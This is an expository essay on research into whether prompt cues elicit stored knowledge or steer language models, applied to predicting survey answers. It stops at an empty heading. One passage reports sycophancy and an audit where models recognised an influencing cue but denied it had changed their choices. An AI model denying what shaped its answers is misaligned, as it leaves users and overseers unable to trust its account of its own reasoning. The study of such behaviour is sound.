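Researchers had much the same argument about simple facts a few years earlier. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ____", and checked whether the model's top choice was correct. One of the models was BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words. Petroni and colleagues presented the score as a lower bound on what a model had stored, since another wording might have produced more correct answers.

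Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, looked for wordings that draw more correct answers from a model. When they asked BERT who developed DirectX, a Microsoft product, its top prediction was Intel. When they used a wording mined from Wikipedia, "____ released the DirectX", its top prediction was Microsoft. Using the best single wording for each type of fact raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%. But always giving the most common answer for each type of fact, without a model, scored 22.0%.

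Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that some prompts scored better mostly because they brought the model's mix of answers closer to the test's. BERT correctly named where a person had worked 11% of the time when completing "x used to work in ____" and 40% of the time when completing "x was born in ____". The second prompt is about birthplaces, but it led BERT to produce a mix of places much closer to the one in the answer key.

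They then built a test in which, for each type of fact, every answer was equally common. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers for each type of fact still made up 52% of its predictions on average, although the five most frequent correct answers covered only 8% of cases. A cue that makes a model choose the popular survey answer more often has the same problem.

Cao and colleagues also tested the effect of context by putting a retrieved paragraph before the sentence. Accuracy rose by 29.3 points when the paragraph contained the answer and fell by 2.1 points when it didn't. When they blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraphs, about half of the overall gain remained, mostly in cases where BERT could work out the missing word from the rest of the paragraph. A context can therefore supply an answer without stating it, as the line about layoffs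 probably does.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, optimised prompts on a training set of facts and applied them to a copy of BERT with random weights, which could not have stored any facts. Some of its answers were still correct because the prompts had picked up regularities in the training facts, for instance that French is by far the most common native language in the data. The researchers then divided the test facts by whether simple models could predict them from such regularities. With ordinary BERT, optimised prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. The smaller gain is probably the best evidence from this period that a prompt can elicit stored facts, although the researchers could not rule out that some of the harder facts were predictable too.

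Kassner and Schütze (2019) also examined steering in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, by putting a misleading word before a sentence that BERT had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". Cao and colleagues cite models' sensitivity to such words as one reason to doubt models as sources of knowledge. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, still considered it unclear whether optimised prompts scored better because they leaked new knowledge into the models.

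### Hidden knowledge in newer models

More recent work gives better evidence that models store facts they don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and compute the share of pairs that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

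$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and $K_q$ is the fraction of those pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If there is one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer outranks three of them, $K_q$ is 0.75. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use the computations inside the model. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

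The researchers tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. On average, the internal score showed 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the external scores. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The gap between internal and external scores was smallest, at 14%, for Llama 3-8B, a close relative of the model in the spending test. The classifier found the stored information without any special prompt, so the study doesn't show that a prompt could have brought it out.

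Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did use prompts. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context like those in its training text, and known if the model can answer every one of several questions about it:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

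Here $g(q)$ is the share of correct responses to $q$. For each fact $f$, the set $E_f$ contains two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The set $Q_f$ contains four questions without the passage.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. The passages given as context did not contain the answers, so this is good evidence that context can elicit knowledge a model already has. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent latent knowledge may often be knowledge that a model can recall in some contexts but not others. Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. The opinions of a small subgroup in a particular year are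 probably more like these facts than like famous ones.

But a typical passage was about 100 words long and came from the page where the fact appears, which makes it a much stronger cue than "in 2022". The researchers also left out facts that change over time or that a model could easily guess, and survey results usually fit both descriptions.

The two 2026 studies on wording differ somewhat. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rephrasing a question in 104 comparisons. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice science test cut the accuracy of three small models by about 12 to 13%, and that frontier models show smaller but visible effects. Most survey questions are also multiple-choice, so a change in a model's score on them may partly reflect how familiar the options look.

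### From a higher score to "the model already knew"

The argument that a cue activated latent knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. With the cue, the model predicted more answers correctly, and chance doesn't explain the rise.
2. The rise came from better information about the people surveyed.
3. The cue did not contain that information.
4. The plain prompt asked the same question.
5. Information that is not in the prompt must come from the weights, so the model already knew.

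In *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, published in The Gradient, researcher Terra Blevins argues that because a prompt contains only instructions or a few examples, nearly all the knowledge used in a good answer "must already be inside the model".

Chance is hard to rule out as the cause of the rise in the spending test, but more data could settle that. Showing that the rise came from better information about people rather than a push toward the popular answer would be harder. Such a push is how "was born in" did better than "used to work in" on a question about workplaces.

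A cue with no facts in it can still contain information because of how someone chose it. Optimisation built regularities from the training facts into Zhong and colleagues' prompts, although the prompts were not readable text. A researcher who tries several cues on a survey and keeps the best one also builds information about the answers into the cue, on a smaller scale. Suppose a question has three options and each of five cues makes the model pick its top option at random. The chance that at least one cue matches the public's most common answer is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%. Nothing suggests that Zhao and colleagues selected their cues this way, but anyone who follows their advice easily could.

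If the plain prompt left out the year, its question was vaguer, and even a model with accurate figures for every year would have to guess which one to give without a cue specifying 2022. Adding that cue does elicit latent knowledge, but in an unremarkable way, because any properly specified question would have had the same effect.

Even when a model draws on information in its weights, it may infer an answer rather than recall a stored one. Calderon and colleagues keep a separate category for facts that a model fails to reproduce in their original context but gets right after reasoning, possibly through inference or educated guessing. Similarly, a model could predict a respondent's answer by combining their conservative politics with general knowledge about environmental debates. The prediction may be just as useful to a researcher, but inferring an answer is different from already knowing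 it, and gives less reason to trust the model on a question where the usual reasoning fails.

Blevins searched the training text of GPT-NeoX, the model in her experiments, and found many worked examples of the tasks she was testing. Published survey tables may also be in a model's training text, so the model could have memorised the results. Memorised results would be latent knowledge in the strictest sense, but recalling them would be little evidence of how well the model predicts answers to new questions.

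### Context that the model writes itself

If the model writes the extra context itself, no outside information enters, so a better answer can't be explained by the prompt supplying new knowledge. Such context can help with factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it got the answer wrong. They then took the facts it had written with reasoning on, which included the other kings, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. With reasoning still off, the model named the right king.

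Across two sets of questions, facts the model wrote itself helped more than meaningless text of similar length. But meaningless text also helped on one set, where repeating "Let me think." in place of the model's reasoning raised accuracy from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2%. Some of the benefit of extra context may therefore come from the additional computation rather than its content.

The facts a model writes in its own reasoning can also mislead it. On the same set of questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

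Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had a model write its own context before predicting respondents' opinions. Their method, ClaimSim, starts from a survey question and a respondent profile. For each trait in the profile, such as "male" or "born in the 1950s", it asks the model five times for a claim that a person with that trait might make about the question. The model then summarises the five claims, noting how many take each position. Finally, the model answers the question with the full profile and all the summaries in the prompt.

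For the statement that children suffer when their mother works for pay, four of the five claims for "male" described benefits and one described harm. All five for "born in the 1950s" described harm, and all five for a higher level of education described benefits. With these claims in the prompt, the model chose "disagree", whereas it chose "strongly disagree" under direct prompting, which asks for the answer straight from the profile.

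Yu and colleagues tested ClaimSim on 16 World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion, with 100 randomly chosen respondents. They compared it with direct prompting and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. All three prompts named the domain, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of domain cues. Distance here is the Wasserstein distance, so lower is better.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy, gender | Accuracy, politics | Distance, gender | Distance, politics | Distance, religion |
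|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Direct | 40% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | Step by step | 40% | 41% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | ClaimSim | 30% | 41% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 | Direct | 40% | 37% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| | Step by step | 41% | 37% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| | ClaimSim | 36% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 | Direct | 33% | 35% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| | Step by step | 42% | 32% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
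| | ClaimSim | 40% | 29% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On gender and politics, ClaimSim was never more accurate than step-by-step prompting, and it beat direct prompting only with Llama 4 on gender. On religion, direct prompting predicted 28 to 33% of answers correctly. Yu and colleagues describe all three methods as only slightly better than random.

ClaimSim spread the answers over more options, and the paper reports that it came closer to the real distribution in most cases. The majority was narrow, as ClaimSim was the closest of the three methods in five of the nine combinations of model and domain and the furthest away in the other four. With GPT-4o mini, it cut the distance from the real distribution from 0.70 to 0.47 on religion but raised it from 0.63 to 0.96 on politics. Its more varied answers were no more accurate on average, with a distance of 0.59 across all nine combinations, compared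 with 0.57 for direct prompting and 0.55 for step-by-step reasoning.

One reason may be that the claims often didn't vary. For half of the questions, the models produced claims on only one side, whatever the respondent's traits. The claims were diverse for all the religion questions but for only 60% of those on gender and 15% of those on politics. Every group's claims, for example, favoured allowing the government to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. Repeating such claims in the prompt gives the model more of its own default view, which may be why the results on politics were so poor for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3. The lack of variety doesn't explain why Llama 4's distribution improved on politics and got worse on religion.

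Conflicting claims did not always help either. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. ClaimSim produced a claim on each side, but the model still answered "disagree".

The comparison also has two problems. First, the step-by-step prompt instructs the model to reason before it chooses, but the required format and the printed examples put the answer before the reasoning. Reasoning written after an answer can't affect it, which may be why this prompt often did little better than the direct one. Second, besides adding claims, the ClaimSim prompt describes them as "intentionally diverse" and instructs the model to weigh counterpoints. These instructions could spread out the answers even if the claims were worthless, in which case the researchers' wording would be steering the model.

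ClaimSim's claims are also mostly arguments, such as that working mothers give their children better opportunities. Predicting a survey requires information about how many people accept an argument, and a model can write the argument without having that information. Because the model writes all the claims, a four-to-one split among five of them is not a small poll of the public. A closer equivalent of the king list would be to prompt the model for what past surveys found and how opinion on the subject has changed before asking for a prediction. Researchers could check those statements against the record, which they can't do with an argument.

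## Mechanisms proposed for the effect

Zhao and colleagues credit the gains on the four spending questions to two mechanisms that reinforce each other: the cue overrides the model's tendency toward shallow pattern matching on complex social issues, and it activates domain knowledge that links an abstract question to real policy. For example, a question about environmental spending could come from almost any country or decade, but once the model connects it with the United States in 2022, it can use what it has stored about that year's laws and arguments.

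The paper tests neither mechanism directly, and the only support it cites for them is a general survey of prompting techniques. It also doesn't define "shallow pattern matching", so it's hard to say when a cue has overridden it. For example, if the phrase "environmental policies" often appeared near complaints about underfunding in the training text, the cue could make "too little" more likely through simple word association, which is itself shallow pattern matching.

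If the cue reduced pattern matching, the predictions should depend less on superficial features such as the order of the answer options. If it activated knowledge of policy, the predictions should change when the policies change. The paper reports only accuracy, which could rise without either of these effects.

Research on prompting suggests four more specific explanations. The cue may change how the model interprets the question, make some answers more likely regardless of the question, change the role the model plays, or hint at the answer the researcher wants.

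### Inference over hidden contexts

Training text comes in many kinds, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer which kind it is processing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models make the same kind of inference from a prompt. For example, Wikipedia biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred this pattern should continue with "Polish".

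In this theory, the model's output is an average over all the contexts that could have produced the prompt, with more weight on the likelier ones. For a survey question with a contextual cue, that gives

$$P(a \mid q, c) = \sum_{z} P(a \mid q, z)\, P(z \mid q, c)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ the question, $c$ the cue and $z$ a possible context, such as a way of reading the question. This version assumes that the cue affects the answer only by changing the weights on the contexts.

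Suppose the question about environmental spending can be read in two ways. The model gives "too little" a probability of 0.8 if the question is about concern for the environment, and 0.4 if it is about a trade-off within a limited budget. The cue raises the weight on the first reading from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Reading | Probability of "too little" | Weight without the cue | Weight with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
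| Environmental concern | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Budget trade-off | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Resulting prediction** | | **0.60** | **0.76** |

The prediction rises by 16 points although the model's information about each reading stays the same. By Bayes' rule, a change in the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 means the cue's words are nine times as likely in a text about environmental concern as in one about budgets.

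The same formula describes both eliciting and steering, which differ in whether the new weights match the respondents' situation. If nine in ten respondents had the environment in mind when they answered, the cue helped the model use its latent knowledge. If half of them were thinking about the budget, the cue pushed the model away from a correct reading. The GSS interviewer reminds respondents that no problem is cheap to solve, so the budget should probably carry some weight.

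An accurate total doesn't show that the model's weights and figures are right either. Suppose respondents were evenly split between the two readings and the true shares saying "too little" were 90% and 60%. The survey result would be 75%. The model's prediction of 76% would be off by only one point, but only because the errors in its weights and figures nearly cancelled out.

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can find the right context when the prompt is made of worked examples. With each example, the weight on a wrong context tends to shrink relative to the weight on the right one, and with enough examples it approaches zero. The proof does not cover a one-line cue. It also requires the right context to be among those the model learned. If the training text contained plenty of environmental campaigning but few reports of how the public answered this question, the model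 might match the cue to the campaigning as the nearest context available.

Tests on real language models give the theory partial support. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the results of biased coin flips. The models broadly updated their predictions as Bayes' rule prescribes, and most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions. The flips also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. A contextual cue is more like a statement than a run of flips, so it may move a model less than the theory would suggest.

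A strict version of the theory has trouble with Llama 3.1-8B, the model in the spending test. When a Bayesian forecaster rereads its own answers, it learns nothing new about the world, so on average its probabilities should not move:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n\right] = \theta_n$$

Here $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the answers so far, $\theta_n$ is the set of probabilities for the next answer, and $k$ is any number of further answers. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that language models break this rule on artificial tasks, and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*, having Llama 3.1-8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

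Kim and colleagues see the violation as largely temporary, though they note that settling does not prove that the probabilities are coherent. But survey researchers usually take one answer per prompt, before the probabilities have settled. The drift also shows that text containing no outside information can change this model's answers.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had more success with the theory on the same model. They asked it whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist. In some runs they also altered the model's internal activity to push it toward or away from the persona. One equation described the results:

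$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + s\,m$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the internal change. The researchers estimated $b$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $s$ from the data. They interpret the examples as evidence for the persona, and the internal change as altering how plausible the persona was to begin with. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at strengths not used in the estimation.

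The two effects add in log-odds, the quantity on the left of the equation. Equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in percentage points. Multiplying the odds by nine raises a probability from 50% to 90%, but from 5% to only 32% and from 90% to 99%. A cue with the same strength on every question could therefore produce different gains, so the wide range of gains on the four spending questions doesn't have to mean that the model knew more about some topics than others. However, the equation comes from prompts with many examples and a choice between two answers, so it may not apply exactly to a single phrase and three options.

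### A shift in the answer prior

A cue could also shift the model's answer prior, which is the probability it gives each answer before taking the particular question into account. If the cue's words often appear with "too little" in the training text, adding them could raise the probability of "too little" for any question, without changing how the model interprets the question.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score that removes the answer prior. In one example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, so most of the probability may go to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets a low probability just because it is a rare phrase.

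Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after a short phrase that indicates only the type of answer:

$$\text{PMI}_{DC}(q, a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $d$ the short phrase. For the sentence "The bar closed because", $d$ is "because". The score is positive if the question makes the answer more likely than the phrase alone does. On a set of common-sense questions, choosing the option with the highest score instead of the highest probability raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7%.

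Holtzman and colleagues also tested the models with the short phrase but no question. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested was right 62.2% of the time with the phrase alone and only 58.5% of the time with the passage and the question. Across four model sizes, accuracy with the phrase alone was either 62.2% or 37.8%. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model always gave the same answer. A model can therefore do fairly well if its prior happens to favour the more common answer.

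The same score could help to show what a contextual cue does. The short phrase would be the cue and the answer format, without the question. Two hypothetical cues both raise the probability of "too little" from 0.60 to 0.76:

| | No cue | Cue that shifts the prior | Cue that changes the effect of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the question | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Probability with the question | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
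| $\text{PMI}_{DC}$ | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The cue that shifts the prior makes "too little" more likely even without a question, so the score stays almost unchanged. The other cue more than doubles the score.

A change in the prior may reflect real public opinion. A model may associate writing about the environment with the view that the government does too little because that view is common among the public. But the association could just as well come from campaigners, who write more than most people.

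Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a case where the association was misleading. They asked GPT-J, an older open model, to label tweets as hateful or neutral. When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model had no preference. When they used random words from the dataset's tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the dataset. The words were in no meaningful order, so the domain's vocabulary was enough to produce the shift.

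Fei and colleagues measured such shifts by the total variation distance between the model's answers after random English words and its answers after random words from the domain. The distance was about 0.45 for the tweets, but words from the domain caused no comparable shift on a set of film reviews. GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on the tasks with the largest shifts, and larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on three such tasks. Dividing out the prior, much as Holtzman and colleagues do, raised scores by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

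Newer models have related problems. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) examines cases where a concept in the prompt influences unrelated parts of the output, and attributes them to associations that models learn in training. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that emotional wording in irrelevant context also carries over into what models write. Larger models had less of this problem than smaller ones in the same family, but changing the prompt did not fix it.

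Llama 3.1-8B had a poor answer prior on at least one survey. In the revised version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues used the model to predict how 3,025 employees rated their stress on a five-point scale. Almost 60% of the employees had chosen the lowest level, but the model spread most of its predictions over the other four. It was right 16.7% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. Any phrase that moved its answers toward the lowest level would have raised accuracy, even if the phrase contained no information about who was stressed.

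Worked examples can also change the predicted shares. In Zhao and colleagues' travel survey, the model chose among ten options. One option made up 82.38% of the predictions when every example showed it, 57.76% when none did, and 80.01% when the researchers picked the examples at random.

The random examples gave almost the same result as the one-sided ones. If the option shown in the one-sided examples was very common in the survey, most of the random examples would have shown it too, which would explain the similarity. Even with no examples of that option, the model chose it more often than the other nine combined, so it must have strongly favored it from the start or inferred it from the rest of the prompt.

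This test can't separate a shift in the prior from inference over contexts. A Bayesian forecaster would also change its predictions after seeing five travellers choose the same option, because their choices are evidence about what travellers do. The one-sided sets were misleading evidence because the researchers chose them for their answers. A phrase about environmental policy contains nobody's answer, so it could affect the prior only through associations.

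### A change of role

A survey prompt can lead a model to answer as the respondent, judge the policy as an expert would, or forecast what someone else will say. The question "Is the country spending too little on protecting the environment?" fits all three roles, and each may lead to a different answer. For example, a model might say "too much" when answering as a retired conservative, while it might say "too little" when answering as a policy analyst.

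The words "Considering the environmental policies of the United States in 2022" sound more like the start of an essay question than something an interviewer would say. They could lead the model to assess the policies as an analyst would instead of answering as the respondent. Its answers would then depend less on the respondent profile, because an analyst's verdict on government spending is the same whoever the respondent is. Accuracy could still rise if that verdict matched the most popular answer, but the model would be worse at predicting how respondents differ.

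How far the cue could change the model's role depends on the rest of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt for the election survey already tells the model to analyse public opinion as a sociologist and political scientist, and to predict how the person would answer. If the spending test used the same instruction, the model was told to forecast opinions with or without the cue. The cue might then have moved it from forecasting opinions to giving its own, or it might not have changed its role.

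Model size may also matter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open models with 200,000 descriptions of invented people and measured the models' political answers. The larger models' answers shifted over a wider range and to more polarised positions. If a cue works by changing the model's role, its effect could be stronger in today's models than in an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024.

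### Guessing what the prompter wants

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In a survey prompt, a mention of environmental policies may suggest that the writer cares about the environment and expects the answer "too little".

The best evidence that short hints can have this effect comes from moral questions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked models from five families to choose between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save, and then added a cue in favour of one option or the other. Some cues stated the user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save…"), while others appealed to emotion, cited a survey or described what a thoughtful assistant would do.

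The cues changed the models' choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed the results by only 1 to 2.5 points. In one extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose an option 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about which side "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the side named.

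Sycophancy can't explain all of these results. On the question of whom to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. For GPT-5.2 without step-by-step reasoning, 73% of the significant effects on a benchmark about social stereotypes did so. The model may have recognised the cue as an attempt at influence and overcorrected. Someone who writes a cue therefore can't assume that it will push the model in the direction it suggests.

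Asking the model whether a cue affected it doesn't help much. In 78% of the trials with a significant effect in the wrong direction, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

Step-by-step reasoning made emotional appeals and statements of the user's preference less effective, but worked examples much more effective. If a survey cue works mainly by hinting at what the researcher wants, its effect should probably shrink when the model reasons before answering.

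These experiments differ from the spending test in two ways that make the comparison uncertain. Their cues named the favoured option, whereas a reference to environmental policies in 2022 names no answer. The models were also making their own choices, and the user's preferences are less relevant when a model has to predict a particular person's answer. Blandfort and colleagues show that one sentence can change a model's choices substantially, but not that a neutral-sounding sentence would do so.

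### Evidence from inside the models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, could in principle show which of these changes a cue produces. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a concept, and the position along it indicates, for example, how left-wing or factual a statement is.

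Political viewpoint seems to have such directions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models' internal activity represents political perspective along roughly straight lines. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) changed the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and this shifted the political leaning of the models' answers in several languages. Models therefore represent viewpoint internally, and this representation affects what they write. If a cue about environmental policy shifted a model's internal activity along such a direction before any question appeared, that would be a sign of steering.

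Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how context changes these representations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. First they trained a simple classifier to tell factual from non-factual answers by the model's internal activity, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they measured how well it separated the two after different conversations:

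$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left( \phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-}) \right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. If the margin is negative, the classifier rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

After one of the conversations, which was about whether the model is conscious, the margin was roughly unchanged for basic science questions but negative for questions about consciousness. The model's accuracy also fell from 86% to 36% on the questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. So context can change how a model represents one subject while leaving others nearly unchanged, which is the kind of selective effect that a domain cue would need to have.

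Some of the results are consistent with the model changing roles. When the researchers replayed an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even a story about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge probably doesn't change. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter version, so it might be small in Llama 3.1-8B.

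The same experiments show why an internal change should not be treated as proof of elicited knowledge. The conversations caused the classifier to score false answers as more factual, even though the researchers had trained it to cope with instructions to answer falsely. If a cue changed how a model represents questions about the environment, researchers would still have to compare the model's predictions with the survey to find out whether they had become more accurate. Lampinen and colleagues also did not establish that these representations cause the model's answers.

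These studies used long conversations, personas or direct changes to the model's internal activity. None tested a short phrase naming a domain and a year, so they show what context can do to a model but not what happened in the spending test.

### What each account predicts

The accounts can all be partly true, because a cue might change how the model interprets the question and also hint at the expected answer. But the accounts make different predictions for cues that Zhao and colleagues didn't try, particularly a cue from the wrong domain, such as a reference to transport policy before a question about welfare.

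If the cue changes the model's role, a cue naming the wrong domain should work about as well as one naming the right domain, because both sound like the start of a policy discussion. If the cue shifts the model's prior over answers, the effect should follow the wrong domain's associations, whatever the question asks. If the model uses the cue to infer the context, the wrong domain should have a smaller effect as long as the question's subject is clear.

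A placebo cue is a less decisive test, because most of the accounts predict that it will have little effect. A neutral cue can also be hard to find. Fei and colleagues found that even "N/A" in place of a text made GPT-J lean toward positive labels on sentiment tasks.

Leaving out the respondent profile tests whether the cue affects the prediction by changing how the model represents the respondent. The table gives the expected change in the predicted shares from the same prompt without a cue.

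| Account | Placebo cue | Wrong-domain cue | Cue without a respondent profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference over hidden contexts | Little change, unless the wording suggests a particular kind of text | Small change if the question's subject is clear, otherwise a move toward the wrong reading | The shares still move, but any gain from using the profile better disappears |
| Shift in the answer prior | Little change if the words have no association with an answer | A move toward the answers associated with the wrong domain, whatever the question | About the same shift in log-odds as with a profile |
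| Change of role | A change if the placebo also sounds like policy analysis | About the same change as with the right domain | A smaller change, because the model has no respondent to stop imitating |
| Guessing the prompter's wishes | Little change if the phrase suggests no preference | A change only if the phrase suggests a preference that applies to the question | As large a change or larger, because the model has less else to go on |

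## Naming a year or a country

The cue about American environmental policies in 2022 combined a country, a year and a subject. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested parts of such cues separately and on a much larger scale. Naming the country made predictions far more accurate, while naming the year made little difference on average. The year did help when the question concerned an older year and opinion had changed a lot since.

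### The effect of naming a country

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models with the World Values Survey (WVS), which has studied people's values in many countries since 1981. They used ten WVS indicators, on subjects such as religion, abortion, national pride and trust in other people, for 40 countries that took part at least three times between 1999 and 2023.

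Each question came with one of three openings. One mentioned only "a population of adults", another named a country, and the last named both a country and the year of one of its surveys, as in "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017." The models output a percentage for every answer option, and the researchers averaged ten responses to each prompt.

They then converted the real and predicted answers into positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard way of comparing national cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. The error is the straight-line distance between the model's position for a country and the survey's:

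$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_s)^2 + (y_m - y_s)^2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the positions on the two axes, $m$ stands for the model and $s$ for the survey. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The table gives each model's average distance from the countries' latest surveys.

| Model | No country or year | Country only | Country and latest survey year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
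| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 0.231 |

Naming the country reduced the error by 0.32 to 0.38 units. Part of that reduction requires no knowledge of particular countries. The models' answers for an unnamed population were so far off that moving them all to the centre of the map would have reduced the error by about 0.09 to 0.22. The remaining 0.16 to 0.25 required moving the answers differently for different countries.

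This is strong evidence that the cue elicited latent knowledge. The word "Iran" contains no information about how Iranians answer questions on religion or trust, so that information must have come from the model's weights. Steering in a fixed direction can't explain the result, because it would have improved the predictions for some countries and worsened them for others, whereas the names moved the predictions to many different parts of the map.

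The prompt without a country is a weak baseline, because a question about an unspecified population has no single correct answer. The result shows that models store a good deal of information about national values and that naming a country is enough to elicit it. It does not show that a cue improves a prompt that already identifies the population.

### Knowledge or stereotype

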